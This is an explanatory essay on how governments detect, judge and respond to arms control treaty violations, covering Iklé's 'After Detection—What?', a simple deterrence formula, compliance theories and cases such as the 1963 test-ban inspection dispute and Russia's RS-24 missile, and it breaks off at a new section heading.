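# After a treaty violation is detected: why governments often fail to respond, and what this means for AI agreements

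## What has to happen between detecting a violation and responding to it?

In an arms control agreement, states promise to limit, destroy or never acquire certain weapons. No world government enforces these promises, so the parties monitor each other. Much of the argument over any new treaty is about how well they can do this, including how many inspections are allowed, how sharp satellite images are, and how small a breach they could detect. But detecting a breach doesn't automatically lead to a response. Officials have to decide that it is a breach, decide whether to say so publicly, choose a response, and sustain it while the other side denies the breach. The strategist Fred Iklé asked in 1961 what comes after detection. His question applies equally to proposed international agreements on AI, which borrow many of their mechanisms from arms control.

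Much of the experience with treaty violations comes from treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia. None of the treaties limiting their nuclear weapons is still in force. The last, New START, expired in February 2026. Russia had suspended its participation in 2023, leaving the treaty a "hollow shell" for its last three years, according to *New START might be dead, but legally binding arms control isn’t* (Albertson, 2026). In late September 2026 the Kremlin was still complaining that talks on a replacement should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). The big multilateral treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons remain in force.

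### From raw data to a sustained response

Getting from the first suspicious image to a working response takes six steps. Someone collects data, analysts interpret them, someone judges that they show a violation, someone announces it, one or more governments choose a response, and those governments carry it out for as long as necessary.

Monitoring means collecting information about what a treaty party is doing. States do part of it with "national technical means", which are satellites, radars and listening equipment that work from outside the other country's territory. *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (Congressional Research Service, 2011) notes that states would run these systems with or without a treaty. On-site inspections and data exchanges, by contrast, exist only because a treaty provides for them. Analysts then sort the images and signals, discard what looks unreliable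 and compare sources. Their picture will have gaps. More data may fill them, or may open new ones if it contradicts the earlier data.

Next, somebody has to compare that picture with the treaty's wording and judge whether the other party is keeping its obligations. This is verification in the strict sense, though people often use the word to include monitoring, as the retired State Department official Edward Ifft points out in *Witness for the Prosecution* (2005). The Congressional Research Service, which briefs the US Congress, calls this stage "essentially a political, rather than technical, process". The wording may be vague, and the evidence will almost certainly be incomplete. The leaders who make the judgement also have to decide whether an ambiguous activity is an acceptable risk.

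A government that has privately concluded that its treaty partner is cheating can stop there. If it continues, it makes a finding, a formal statement that a party has violated the agreement. It then has to choose a response, which here means anything a state does because of a violation, from a private complaint to war. Finally, it has to sustain that response, a step that is easy to forget. Sanctions have to be enforced year after year, and a new weapons programme needs money in successive budgets, often under a different government from the one that started it.

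### Who takes each step

In a treaty between two states, each government does all of this for itself. The US–Soviet and US–Russian treaties created no independent organisation to gather data, settle disputes or enforce the rules, as Podvig and Woolf (2019) explain in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*. Instead, each treaty had a joint commission, a standing body where delegations from both sides raised doubts and heard explanations. The 1972 SALT accords had the Standing Consultative Commission, the 1987 treaty banning ground-launched intermediate-range missiles had the Special Verification Commission, and the two START treaties had commissions of their own. The commissions met in secret, could discuss classified material, and dealt mostly with technical matters. By 2005, according to Ifft, the commission for the first START treaty had issued more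 than 100 agreements and joint statements.

A commission of two countries cannot settle a dispute by majority vote, so if an explanation does not satisfy the side that asked for it, the matter goes up to ministers and presidents. In the extreme case, one side leaves the treaty. Inspectors have an even narrower role and may record an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This makes their visits less confrontational and allows evidence from other sources to be considered.

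The United States formally assesses compliance with arms control agreements every year. Federal law requires the president to send Congress a compliance report by 15 April, according to the summary in PolicyRisk's *§2593a Annual Report to Congress*. The State Department prepares the report from evidence supplied by intelligence agencies, and the Director of National Intelligence must concur (U.S. Department of State, 2024). The 2025 edition, *Adherence to and Compliance with Arms Control, Nonproliferation, and Disarmament Agreements*, covers US compliance first, then that of other countries. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2009), no other nation made a formal assessment of this kind at the end of 2009.

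In treaties with many members, an inspectorate (the permanent technical staff of an international organisation) collects and interprets data, and a council of member states decides what the results mean. For the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) report non-compliance to the agency's Director General, who passes the report to a Board of Governors drawn from member states. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the staff of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons must tell its Executive Council about any doubts about compliance, and the council determines whether a party has broken the rules. A party that suspects another of cheating can also request a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to the suspected site, but no party had done so as of 2019 (Revill, Borrie and colleagues, *Compliance and Enforcement*,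 2019).

The UN Security Council, which sits above these councils, can impose sanctions that bind every state and can authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the decision. The treaty organisations have much weaker powers. Their decisions do not bind the parties in the same way, and in hard cases they can do little more than refer the matter to the Security Council.

Treaties differ greatly in how much the inspectorate contributes to the judgement. The Biological Weapons Convention is at the low end, with a support unit that had three staff in 2019 and no mandate to detect or raise violations. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not yet in force, has a worldwide network of sensors and a data centre that sends raw and processed results to all members, but its designers left the verdict to the members. Chalmers and Wingo (2024) set out the procedure in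 *Enforcing the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*. A worried state may ask the suspected state directly, which then has 48 hours to answer, or ask the treaty's Executive Council to obtain an answer, which should arrive within 96 hours. It may also request an on-site inspection, which at least 30 of the council's 51 members must approve. Few governments can read seismic data with confidence. Ifft asks how a state such as Bolivia could form its own view on technical activities in Iran. Many smaller states rely on the organisation's staff or council to do this for them.

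### The range of responses

Revill and colleagues list 15 tools for dealing with non-compliance, from help with drafting legislation to military strikes. The rough scale below combines these with the military and treaty-ending options that the Congressional Research Service describes.

| Response | What it costs the state that uses it |
|---|---|
| Waiting, with no approach to the violator | The violation may grow, and others may conclude that cheating is safe |
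| Private questions, through diplomats or a joint commission | Time, and hints about what its intelligence services can see |
| Technical or legal help | Money and experts, wasted if the violation is deliberate |
| A public finding | Pressure to release secret evidence, and embarrassment if nothing follows |
| Suspending the violator's rights in a treaty body, such as its vote or technical aid | Diplomatic effort to win the votes, and perhaps the violator's cooperation with inspectors |
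| Referral to the UN Security Council | Control over what happens next |
| Economic sanctions | Lost trade, and quarrels with partners who lose more |
| Strengthening its own forces within the treaty's limits | Several years of military spending |
| Suspending its own treaty duties | Its standing as the law-abiding party, if others doubt the evidence |
| Withdrawal from the treaty | Inspections and data, and any legal limit on the other side in a two-party treaty |
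| Military action | Lives, retaliation and possibly a wider war |

The order is approximate, because broad sanctions can hurt more than a withdrawal that both sides half wanted. "Suspension" has two meanings here. A treaty body can suspend a member's rights, or a state can temporarily stop performing its own duties. Treaty law allows the second after a sufficiently serious violation, called a "material breach".

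Many treaties build the lower part of this scale into their procedures, which start with consultations and fact-finding and move on to lost privileges or sanctions. Dunworth (2019), in *Compliance and Enforcement in WMD-Related Treaties*, calls this a compliance "ladder" and adds that climbing it takes political support at every rung. A state that withdraws from a treaty chooses to give up information about the other parties, and this loss is easy to underrate. Senator Jon Kyl warned of the same loss when the first START treaty was about to expire in 2009, saying that the United States would lose "a significant source of information" about Russian nuclear forces.

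The responses also differ in what they do to the violator. A state that answers illegal missiles by building missiles of its own is taking a restorative measure, which only puts the injured party back where it would have been without the agreement. The violator loses only its head start. A punitive measure leaves the violator worse off than if it had complied. Governments usually hope trade sanctions will do this, though some commentators Dunworth cites think sanctions often backfire.

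Many violations are too minor to call for a forceful response. States file declarations late, get their figures wrong or misunderstand a rule, and Ifft observes that a zero-tolerance policy for such lapses would catch many countries, including the United States. Other violations have little substance but become political issues because legislators or the press take them up. Treaty designers worry most about militarily significant violations, which are large enough to change the balance of power if nobody responds.

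No fixed number determines when a violation is large enough to matter. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, observed that officials within a single government argue at length over what scale of evasion would matter. The answer can also change with a country's own plans. In 2002, Defense Secretary Donald Rumsfeld told senators that the United States no longer sized its forces against a Russian threat. The Congressional Research Service concluded that even if Russia had ignored the treaty signed that year and kept its extra warheads, the United States would have had no reason to add any of its own.

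### Detection in time to respond

No monitoring system catches every violation, so negotiators need to decide how much detection is enough. In the 1970s, US officials called a treaty "adequately" verifiable if they had high confidence of detecting militarily significant violations early enough to respond and cancel out the danger. The Reagan administration thought this too lax and called its stricter standard "effective" verification. It wanted to catch smaller violations too, because a Soviet Union that broke treaties at will could do political damage even without gaining a military advantage. In practice, the two standards were much alike when officials had to defend a treaty before the Senate. In the mid-1980s, SIPRI reviewed almost 40 years of experience and concluded that a verification system could stay workable only under the older standard of detecting significant violations in time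 for an appropriate response.

The test compares how long a violation needs to become dangerous with how long the victim needs to detect and offset it. This comparison rests on the political assumption that the victim will start offsetting the violation once it knows about it. The Congressional Research Service states that judging a treaty verifiable does not address whether the United States could or would respond to a violation. Many American analysts of the 1970s and 1980s opposed treaties with Moscow because they expected that the Soviets would cheat and that Washington would detect the cheating but lack either the weapons or the will to respond. Some later assessments account for part of this problem. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* includes the difficulty of responding among the factors that determine whether verification is effective.

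Suppose two neighbours, Arden and Belmark, agree to keep no more than 100 mobile missile launchers each, and Belmark secretly starts to build 40 more. Arden's general staff believes that the extra launchers would tip the balance 18 months after work begins, and that Arden could protect itself by dispersing and sheltering its own launchers, which would take 12 months. Arden's satellites photograph the new assembly hall in month 3. On paper, the treaty passes the test, because if Arden started at once it would finish in month 15, with three months to spare.

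Arden's analysts need until month 5 to rule out the innocent explanation that the hall produces heavy cranes. In month 6, ministers accept that the hall is probably a violation. They would rather ask than accuse, so Arden's delegation raises it in the joint commission. Belmark's delegation requests time to consult its capital and responds in month 10 with a brochure for the cranes. Arden announces a finding in month 11. The cabinet then spends a month choosing between sanctions, which would hurt Arden's exporters, and the shelters, which nobody has budgeted for. It picks the shelters. Construction runs from month 12 to month 24, finishing six months too late.

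Nobody in Arden missed anything or acted foolishly. Several of the delays had good reasons, because a government that skips the analysis or the private questions will sometimes accuse an innocent neighbour. But the design allowed three months for everything between detection and the start of work, and the people involved took nine. Ministers could have delayed further, until after an election, without any change in how well the satellites worked.

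American, Soviet and later Russian negotiators allowed for this. Because their treaties had no enforcement machinery, Podvig and Woolf write, the two sides normally designed them to withstand a significant violation and still leave enough time for an adequate response. Large arsenals made that easier, because 40 extra launchers matter much less to a state that already has a thousand. With forces as small as Arden's, there are only a few months to respond, and the outcome depends on how fast a cabinet can decide.

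## Why does a high chance of detection not deter cheating by itself?

Belmark began building its 40 extra launchers knowing that Arden had satellites. If its leaders expected Arden to take two years to protect itself, they had little reason to stop, even though someone would almost certainly photograph the assembly hall. People who argue about verification often overlook this because they treat detection itself as the penalty.

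Fred Iklé wrote *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960) while working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute with close ties to the US Air Force. The paper argues that the risk of detection will not deter a state from cheating unless the state also fears consequences that outweigh its gains. It then examines four consequences: the reaction of world opinion, the political reaction of the injured country, restorative military measures, and punitive measures. Iklé's better-known article, "After Detection—What?", appeared in the magazine *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961, when the main proposal under discussion was a ban on nuclear tests. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) summarises the article and asks how well it had aged.

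### Iklé's argument, and how it looked in 2001

Iklé wrote that a government expecting detection can still hope to "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction". It might discourage a response by threatening to make a crisis worse, circumvent sanctions by arranging other suppliers, or accept the consequences.

Iklé thought that world opinion would rarely lead to political or military changes that hurt the violator, because the public forgets quickly. The injured government remembers longer, but it has other business with the violator. By the time it has proof, the cheating is already done, and undoing it may seem less important than some long-term policy that is going well. Economic and political sanctions would worry a cautious government more than a reckless one and would be hard to keep up. Iklé doubted that they would work without military measures behind them. International organisations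 could help to maintain the pressure, but a violator could exploit their weaknesses.

Restorative military measures have a different flaw. Iklé wrote that the cheat's bet is "heads you lose, tails we're even". If nobody notices or nobody acts, the cheat comes out ahead, and if the victim does act, the cheat is no worse off than if it had never signed. In the punitive response Iklé had in mind, the victim would take the violation as evidence of aggressive intent, give up on negotiated limits and spend heavily on its forces for years. The violator would then have to weigh a quick gain against a long military decline. But this response would also be expensive for the victim and would risk a more dangerous arms race, and the victim would have to convince the violator beforehand that it was willing to accept both.

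Roberts, an analyst at the Institute for Defense Analyses, could challenge this argument with evidence from forty years of treaties. By 2001 the United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many of them with inspectorates and councils that Iklé had not foreseen. All five permanent members of the Security Council belonged to the main treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. Governments had learned to aim sanctions at particular companies. The worst violators by then were isolated and fairly weak states, which made joint action against them easier to imagine than action against Moscow had been.

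Other changes made a response harder. The line between permitted and forbidden work in a biological laboratory is often unclear, whereas a nuclear test is unambiguous. In a treaty with many members, a violation may threaten only the violator's neighbours, so the rest have little reason to help enforce the treaty. Even a restorative response was sometimes unavailable. The United States gave up its biological weapons in 1969 and saw little use for them, so it was not going to build a new stock in response to Russian violations.

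Roberts found few cases in which anyone had restored compliance, except where the violator's government had changed, as in Russia. Iraq and North Korea had by then resisted returning to compliance for about a decade. Roberts concluded that the problem had changed "hardly at all", although the context had changed fundamentally.

*Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018), a later study, supports this with four long disputes: Germany after 1919, the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, Iraq and North Korea. Fear of detection and response restrained Germany and Iraq somewhat. It did not stop the Soviet Union from building the radar, because Soviet leaders assumed that the American reaction would be tolerable. Koch and colleagues admit that critics could call the sample skewed, since all four cases involve cheating. The sample cannot show how often fear of detection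 works, because a government that considers cheating and decides against it seldom leaves evidence of that decision.

### The violator's calculation

Iklé's reasoning fits into a simple formula. It is an illustration, and the numbers below are invented. Cheating pays if

G > d × r × L

where G is what the violator gains by cheating, d is the chance that others detect it, r is the chance that detection brings a response, and L is the loss that the response inflicts, including any of the gain that it takes away. The values that matter are the violator's own estimates.

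Suppose a violator gains 10 from cheating (G) and would lose 30 if anyone responded (L). Monitoring is excellent, with a 0.95 chance of detection (d), but the violator sees only a 0.2 chance that anyone will respond once the violation is detected (r). The expected loss is 0.95 × 0.2 × 30, or 5.7, which is less than the gain, so cheating is still worthwhile. Perfect detection would raise the expected loss only to 6. If monitoring stays the same and r rises to 0.5, the expected loss becomes 14.25 and cheating is no longer worthwhile.

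| Case (G = 10 throughout) | d | r | L | Expected loss | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent monitoring, response unlikely | 0.95 | 0.2 | 30 | 5.7 | Yes |
| Perfect monitoring, response unlikely | 1 | 0.2 | 30 | 6 | Yes |
| Excellent monitoring, response as likely as not | 0.95 | 0.5 | 30 | 14.25 | No |
| Restorative response, as likely as not | 0.95 | 0.5 | 10 | 4.75 | Yes |
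| Restorative response, everything certain | 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | Breaks even |

With these values, even certain detection cannot deter cheating if r is below one third, because the expected loss is less than 10. If r is 0.5, monitors need to catch only slightly more than two thirds of violations. A treaty with mediocre monitoring can therefore deter cheating better than one with perfect monitoring if the victim is sufficiently more likely to respond.

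The last two rows show Iklé's point about restorative measures. A response that only cancels the gain makes L equal to G, so the expected loss cannot exceed the gain of 10. It reaches 10 only if detection and response are both certain, in which case the cheater breaks even.

The formula treats the chance of detection (d) and the chance of a response (r) as independent, but they are not. A photograph clear enough to convince a sceptical parliament raises both. Some of the money governments spend on monitoring is useful mainly because it makes a response more likely.

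### Why the victim may choose not to respond

Another problem with the formula is that r depends on a decision the injured government has yet to make, yet the formula treats it as a fixed property of the treaty. That government will compare what it would gain by responding with what it would lose.

Suppose that a full response would do Arden 12 units of harm, counting money, lost trade and the risk of a wider quarrel, and 8 units of good, counting restored safety and the warning to other would-be cheats. Arden will not respond, even though the response would do Belmark 30 units of harm. Belmark can work this out before it cheats. Arden could announce in advance that it will always respond, and it would be better off if Belmark believed this. But Belmark knows that once the violation has happened, carrying out the threat would do Arden more harm than good.

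A heavier penalty may not help. Harsher sanctions usually do more harm to the state that imposes them, so it is less likely to use them. If Arden doubled L to 60 and this halved r from 0.2 to 0.1, the expected loss would still be 5.7.

There is evidence that this comparison tends to favour the violator. Koch and colleagues suggest that differences in stakes and resolve may be the most important influence on whether states cheat. In three of their four cases, the violator generally cared far more about keeping what it had than the enforcers cared about taking it away. Germany wanted to be a great power again, while Britain and France had by 1927 tired of enforcing its disarmament. A violator can also give the victim less reason to act. Germany and Iraq both made partial concessions when they were caught, which left the other side with less to gain from a confrontation.

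Some governments want enforcement to be weak. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) describes this in trade agreements. Political leaders know that at some point, perhaps in a recession, an industry at home will press them hard for protection, so they agree on penalties that are high enough to prevent constant cheating but low enough to let them cheat when they need to. A government that expects to break a rule one day has a reason to keep both r and L modest.

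### Violators who never did the calculation

All of this assumes that a violator weighs gains against losses. Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes argue in *On Compliance* (1993) that violators rarely do. Both were lawyers who had served in the US government. Their work became the basis of what critics call the "managerial" school, which sees most violations as problems to manage rather than offences to punish.

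Chayes and Chayes concede that nobody can measure how often states keep their treaties overall, and they treat a general tendency to comply as a working assumption. One reason for it is that governments have limited time for decisions, so once a treaty is in force, officials follow it by default, as they follow other rules. An official who wants to break it has to persuade the rest. States also choose which treaties to join, and years of bargaining inside and between governments usually produce terms that fit their interests reasonably well. Breaking a treaty also provokes a stronger reaction than doing the same thing where no treaty exists. Chayes and Chayes expect that if the Soviet Union had built a nationwide missile defence with no treaty against it, the United States would have made some suitable military or political move. They expect that building it in breach of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic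 Missile Treaty would have provoked a hostile reaction across the whole relationship. If they are right, a treaty itself raises r.

Chayes and Chayes give three main reasons for apparent treaty violations. The first is that treaty language is often ambiguous. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required early-warning radars to be on the edge of the national territory, and the Soviet Union put some as far as 400 kilometres from the border. The United States put covers over missile silos during building work, despite a promise not to hide such things from satellites. The second reason is that states may lack the capacity to do what they promised. After the Soviet Union broke up, many of its successor states seemed to lack the money or expertise to destroy weapons on schedule. A government that promises to cut sulphur emissions by 30 percent depends on power stations and drivers that it only partly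 controls. The third reason is that the social and economic changes such treaties require take years.

Penalties do little about any of these problems. A threat does not clarify a vague clause or fund a bankrupt ministry. Chayes and Chayes add that sanctions are expensive, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, so states seldom use them. In practice, compliance comes mostly from talks, technical help and openness.

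They also answer Iklé. In a passage that Downs and colleagues quote, they argue that a high probability of discovery deters a deliberate violator even without sanctions, because it reduces the expected benefit. In the formula, detection would make G smaller. This is plausible for cheating that depends on surprise, such as hiding missiles for a first strike. It is much less plausible for a radar, which works just as well when everyone knows where it is. Even hidden missiles lose value after discovery only if the other side responds, for example by dispersing its own forces. Downs and colleagues draw on Iklé to make this objection, arguing that openness matters because of the reaction it provokes, and that this reaction is enforcement.

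A managerial approach can also go wrong, because tolerating an ambiguous case can teach the other side that a response is unlikely. The United States did not react to earlier Soviet radars 400 kilometres inside the border, and Chayes and Chayes report that some observers thought this had encouraged the Soviet Union to site the Krasnoyarsk radar about 700 kilometres inside.

### Russia and the ozone layer

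The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, is a good test of the managerial view. It required industrialised countries to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the beginning of 1996. In 1995 Russia told the other parties that it would miss the deadline. Its economy had shrunk drastically since the end of the Soviet Union, and its factories could not afford to switch to substitutes.

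Russia announced its violation in advance, so it was probably not hoping to escape notice. The other parties responded largely as Chayes and Chayes would advise. At a meeting in Vienna in December 1995, they supported international funding for the Russian phase-out, on condition that Russia report its data and progress. Donor governments later helped pay to close the factories, and Russia stopped making CFCs at the end of 2000, almost five years late. A fine seems unlikely to have achieved this sooner.

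But the response also put pressure on Russia, which could lose the money if it failed to report. The Vienna decision restricted its exports of CFCs, over Russian objections. Some of the Russians involved had a profit motive, not just a shortage of funds. In the mid-1990s, smugglers made good profits selling Russian CFCs in Western countries that had already stopped producing them.

Downs and colleagues dismiss the protocol as a weak test because it required little. They cite economists who found that it mostly formalized reductions polluters were already prepared to make, and they note that most of the cuts came before ratification. That may be fair to the protocol as a whole, but for Russia in 1996, stopping on time would have been a large and costly change. Russia eventually made that change because others helped pay for it. In the formula, the donors lowered G, the gain from carrying on,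 whereas punishment would have raised L.

The parties could also tolerate a delay. Five more years of Russian CFCs did some damage to the ozone layer, but they gave Russia no leverage over other states. If Arden gave Belmark five years and a grant to dismantle its launchers, Arden would be exposed to them for most of that time, and other states would learn that they could get grants by building illegal launchers. Help is appropriate when a violator wants to comply but can't, and when delay is tolerable.

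### Deeper agreements need larger penalties

The main argument of Downs and colleagues is that high compliance with little enforcement may only mean that states chose easy treaties, since states avoid treaties they expect to see broken. In their analogy, a school board cuts most of its orchestras' rehearsals, and the orchestras still make few mistakes. A board member might decide that rehearsals are useless, overlooking the possibility that the orchestras had switched to easier music.

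On this view, a treaty's difficulty depends on its depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Downs and colleagues model two countries that both have tariffs of 100 percent and are considering a joint cut. If one cheats, the other punishes it by returning to high tariffs for some number of periods. As the agreed cut gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. A 5 percent cut requires a threat of only two periods of punishment. A cut of about 37 percent requires a threat of permanent punishment, and no threat of this kind can sustain a deeper cut. The exact figures depend on the model's assumptions, but the general rule is that a punishment must hurt the violator at least as much as cheating benefited it. Whether the punishment matches the harm to the victim may matter for fairness, but it doesn't affect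 deterrence.

From 1954 to 1978, an international regime limited the oil that tankers could discharge at sea, but discharges ran far above the limit. Governments then required tankers to carry separate ballast tanks, and compliance was almost perfect even though the tanks were expensive for owners. Detection became easier because an inspector in port could check for the tanks. The penalty also grew, because a port could now detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day, far more than the usual fine. The threat was credible because a port loses very little by holding a foreign ship for a day. Since the chance of detection, the size of the penalty and the credibility of the threat all increased together, the improvement can't be credited to detection or punishment alone.

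In arms control the evidence is more mixed. Two cases support Downs and colleagues. The US–Soviet agreements of the 1970s were shallow, and SALT II, signed in 1979, would have let the two sides' nuclear weapons increase by 50 to 70 percent. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was much more ambitious, and its members broke it repeatedly. A Japanese cruiser exceeded its announced size by 20 percent, and two American aircraft carriers were about 3,000 tons over the limit. The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the first START treaty are evidence against Downs and colleagues, since they required deep cuts and had almost no penalties. Downs and colleagues reply that these cuts may be less deep than they look, because the Soviet system that would otherwise have kept the weapons was disappearing. This is reasonable, but it also makes their theory hard to disprove, since nearly every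 deep treaty that worked can be explained by some change in circumstances.

The two schools disagree less than they appear to. Chayes and Chayes accept that deliberate violations happen, and Downs and colleagues accept that most states comply with most existing treaties. They differ over what to expect from more demanding agreements, for which past compliance rates are a poor guide. A treaty that requires states to give up something they badly want creates a large G, so it has to rely on d, r and L to deter cheating.

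### Gray's paradox

The strategist Colin Gray argued in *House of Cards* (1992), which Koch and colleagues quote, that real arms control is possible only between states that do not need it. Friendly states can easily agree to limit their weapons, but they gain little by it. Enemies would gain a great deal, but their hostility makes each want an advantage over the other, and that motive defeats the agreement. In the formula, G is largest where a treaty would be most useful. Better procedures can't remove the problem, because a treaty limits some weapons and leaves the rivalry in place.

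SALT II fits both this argument and Downs's, since two rivals agreed to limits that closely matched what they already planned to build. Opponents of arms control also like to quote Iklé to support this argument. Roberts finds this ironic, because Iklé had proposed a programme for deterring evasion, though its prospects were doubtful, and later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency.

Gray concludes too quickly that hostile states have nothing to gain from a treaty. Enemies can both want to avoid an expensive race that leaves neither ahead, and both can want to know what the other will build. These benefits are modest, but only rivals need them. American defence officials repeatedly told Congress during the Cold War that treaties with Moscow made military planning easier, as Chayes and Chayes note.

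The paradox also does not explain why the same two rivals can keep one treaty and not another. The Obama administration accused Russia of breaking the treaty on intermediate-range missiles while continuing to certify that Russia was complying with New START. Relations between the two countries were equally bad in both cases, but the treaties restricted Russia in different ways. Russia's deployed forces were already below New START's limits when it took effect in 2011. The missile treaty barred Russia from having a type of weapon that China and several other countries near Russia were free to build.

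## Who decides that a violation has occurred, and how much evidence is enough?

Early in 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Several kinds of sensor could detect tests in the air, under water and in space. But the instruments of the time had trouble telling an underground explosion from an earthquake, as Goodby recalls in *The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961–63*. Inspectors could find out which it was by visiting the site, but the Soviet Union regarded such visits as a cover for spying. It offered two or three a year, and the United States wanted seven.

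An article in War on the Rocks, an online magazine on military strategy, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept, and no instrument had produced either one.

### Three inspections or seven

The American number began as a ratio of one inspection for every five tremors that seismologists could not identify, as the chief US negotiator, Arthur Dean, explained in *Telegram 3127 from New York, February 25* (1963). Soviet scientists expected at most 60 such tremors a year, which gave 12 inspections. American scientists expected many more, so Washington set a ceiling of 20. Late in 1962, after progress in seismology, Dean lowered the number to between eight and ten, but there was still no seismological reason for choosing one in five as the ratio.

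The number of inspections the Soviet Union offered had little to do with tremors. Moscow had offered three in August 1960, according to TIME's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It later withdrew the offer, then returned to two or three. In his reply to Kennedy's *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing* (1963), Khrushchev wrote that inspection was generally unnecessary and that he was accepting a small quota solely to reach agreement. Dean thought a quota of two or three would in practice mean one, because the United States would never dare to use its last inspection and using the first would start an argument about the rest.

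Officials in Washington disagreed about how much inspection was enough. On 6 February 1963 William Foster, who ran the US arms control agency, briefed John McCone, the director of the CIA. According to McCone's note, Foster expected 40 or 50 unidentified tremors a year (State Department, *Memorandum for the File*, 1963). The official position was ten inspections, but Foster would have accepted six. Twelve days later Defense Secretary Robert McNamara told Kennedy that six, or eight to ten, would be enough to rule out a significant test (State Department, *Memorandum for the Record, February 19*, 1963). McCone believed that the Soviet Union could run a useful series of tests under the proposed system without being detected.

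A rough calculation shows what they were arguing about. Suppose that six of a year's 50 suspicious tremors are secret tests. (McCone's note mentions a new American bomb that needed six or eight more tests.) Suppose also that inspectors choose sites at random and recognise a test whenever they visit one. The chance that they miss all six is the number of ways to pick their sites from the 44 earthquakes, divided by the number of ways to pick them from all 50 tremors. The right-hand column assumes that intelligence first rules out half of the tremors, which Foster thought possible.

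| Inspections a year | Chance of catching at least one of six tests, 50 tremors | Same, 25 tremors |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 32% | 58% |
| 7 | 62% | 90% |
| 10 | 76% | 97% |
| 20 | 96% | 100% |

Three inspections with good intelligence catch a cheat almost as often as seven without it. So the right number of inspections depended partly on how far officials trusted their secret sources. McCone had little trust in them, because they relied on intercepted messages and the Soviet Union could switch to land lines. The right number also depended on what risk of exposure would deter a Soviet leader and how much harm a few missed tests would do. Officials tried the statistics that February, and Smith reported in *Memorandum from Col. Smith to Gen. Taylor, February 18* that the statistics now made the whole proposed system look unsound.

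In April, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, wrote to Khrushchev that the gap reflected "two different lines of reasoning" but should not be impossible to close. Their letter, in the State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1963), also listed unsettled questions about how inspections would work, so the number of inspections was not the only obstacle. In July Khrushchev withdrew even his offer of two or three inspections, according to the State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*. The treaty the three governments signed in August banned tests everywhere except underground.

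### The threshold for an accusation

A government that suspects a violation has to set a level of doubt too. It can accuse an innocent state, or it can let a guilty one carry on. Let p be the probability, in its own estimate, that the other side is cheating. F is what it would lose by accusing an innocent state. M is what it would lose by ignoring a real violation, after deducting what it would cost to act. Accusing makes sense if p × M is greater than (1 − p) × F, which is the same as

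p > F / (F + M)

In the earlier example, Arden's neighbour Belmark is building illegal missile launchers. Arden has a lot to lose from the launchers (M = 9) and little from a diplomatic quarrel (F = 3), so it should accuse Belmark once it is more than 25 percent sure. Its ally Corrin is far from the launchers and sells Belmark most of its machinery. For Corrin, M is 3 and F is 9, so the threshold is 75 percent. If both countries' analysts put the probability of a violation at 60 percent, Arden will consider the case proven and Corrin will call the evidence thin.

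Corrin's ministers may be sincere when they say the evidence is too weak, because it falls short of their own threshold. Saying so is also easier than admitting that they put exports first. More evidence might persuade them to act if it raised the probability of a violation above 75 percent. But if acting would harm Corrin more than the violation does, M is zero or less, and no amount of evidence will be enough.

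### A new missile and a red box

Even when everyone accepts the facts, they may disagree about what the treaty forbids. The 1963 treaty avoided the inspection problem by leaving out underground tests, but it did forbid any that spread radioactive debris beyond a country's borders. Some Soviet underground tests leaked only gas. Whether gas counted as debris depended on whether one read the English or the Russian text, because the Russian word "osadki" differed slightly in meaning from "debris" and both texts were equally authentic. *Assessing Compliance with Arms Control Treaties* (2007), by a group of experts that met at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy, gives this as one of several disputes over interpretation.

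In 2007 the United States and Russia used the same kind of flexibility to avoid a dispute. The first START treaty prohibited adding warheads to an existing type of missile. It also required any new type to differ substantially from the old ones, so that nobody could evade the rule by renaming a missile. Russia was then replacing ageing missiles that carried several warheads each with the only long-range land-based missile it was producing, the single-warhead Topol-M, so its warhead total was about to fall steeply. To prevent this, Russia put several warheads on the Topol-M, tested it, and declared it a new type, the RS-24.

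Podvig and Woolf write that Russia's handling of the RS-24 missile would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of warheads it could not otherwise have deployed. The United States apparently made a political decision not to pursue it. The treaty's joint commission still had to give inspectors a way to tell the RS-24 from another, essentially identical missile. The delegations agreed that Russia would mark the RS-24's launcher with paint and attach a red-painted box to the front of the missile's container. With the box in place, the RS-24 complied with the letter of the treaty.

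There was a reasonable case for this. The treaty had two years left to run, and a public accusation would have endangered its inspections without necessarily stopping the missile. But nobody could have predicted the outcome from the evidence or the military stakes. Washington responded far more forcefully to the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, demanding that Moscow demolish it completely, even though Podvig and Woolf consider its military significance questionable. The accusation that the radar violated the ABM Treaty became public soon after President Reagan had announced a plan for a national missile defence, which the ABM Treaty also did not permit. The accusation helped his administration answer critics of that plan.

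### South Korea and the word "non-compliance"

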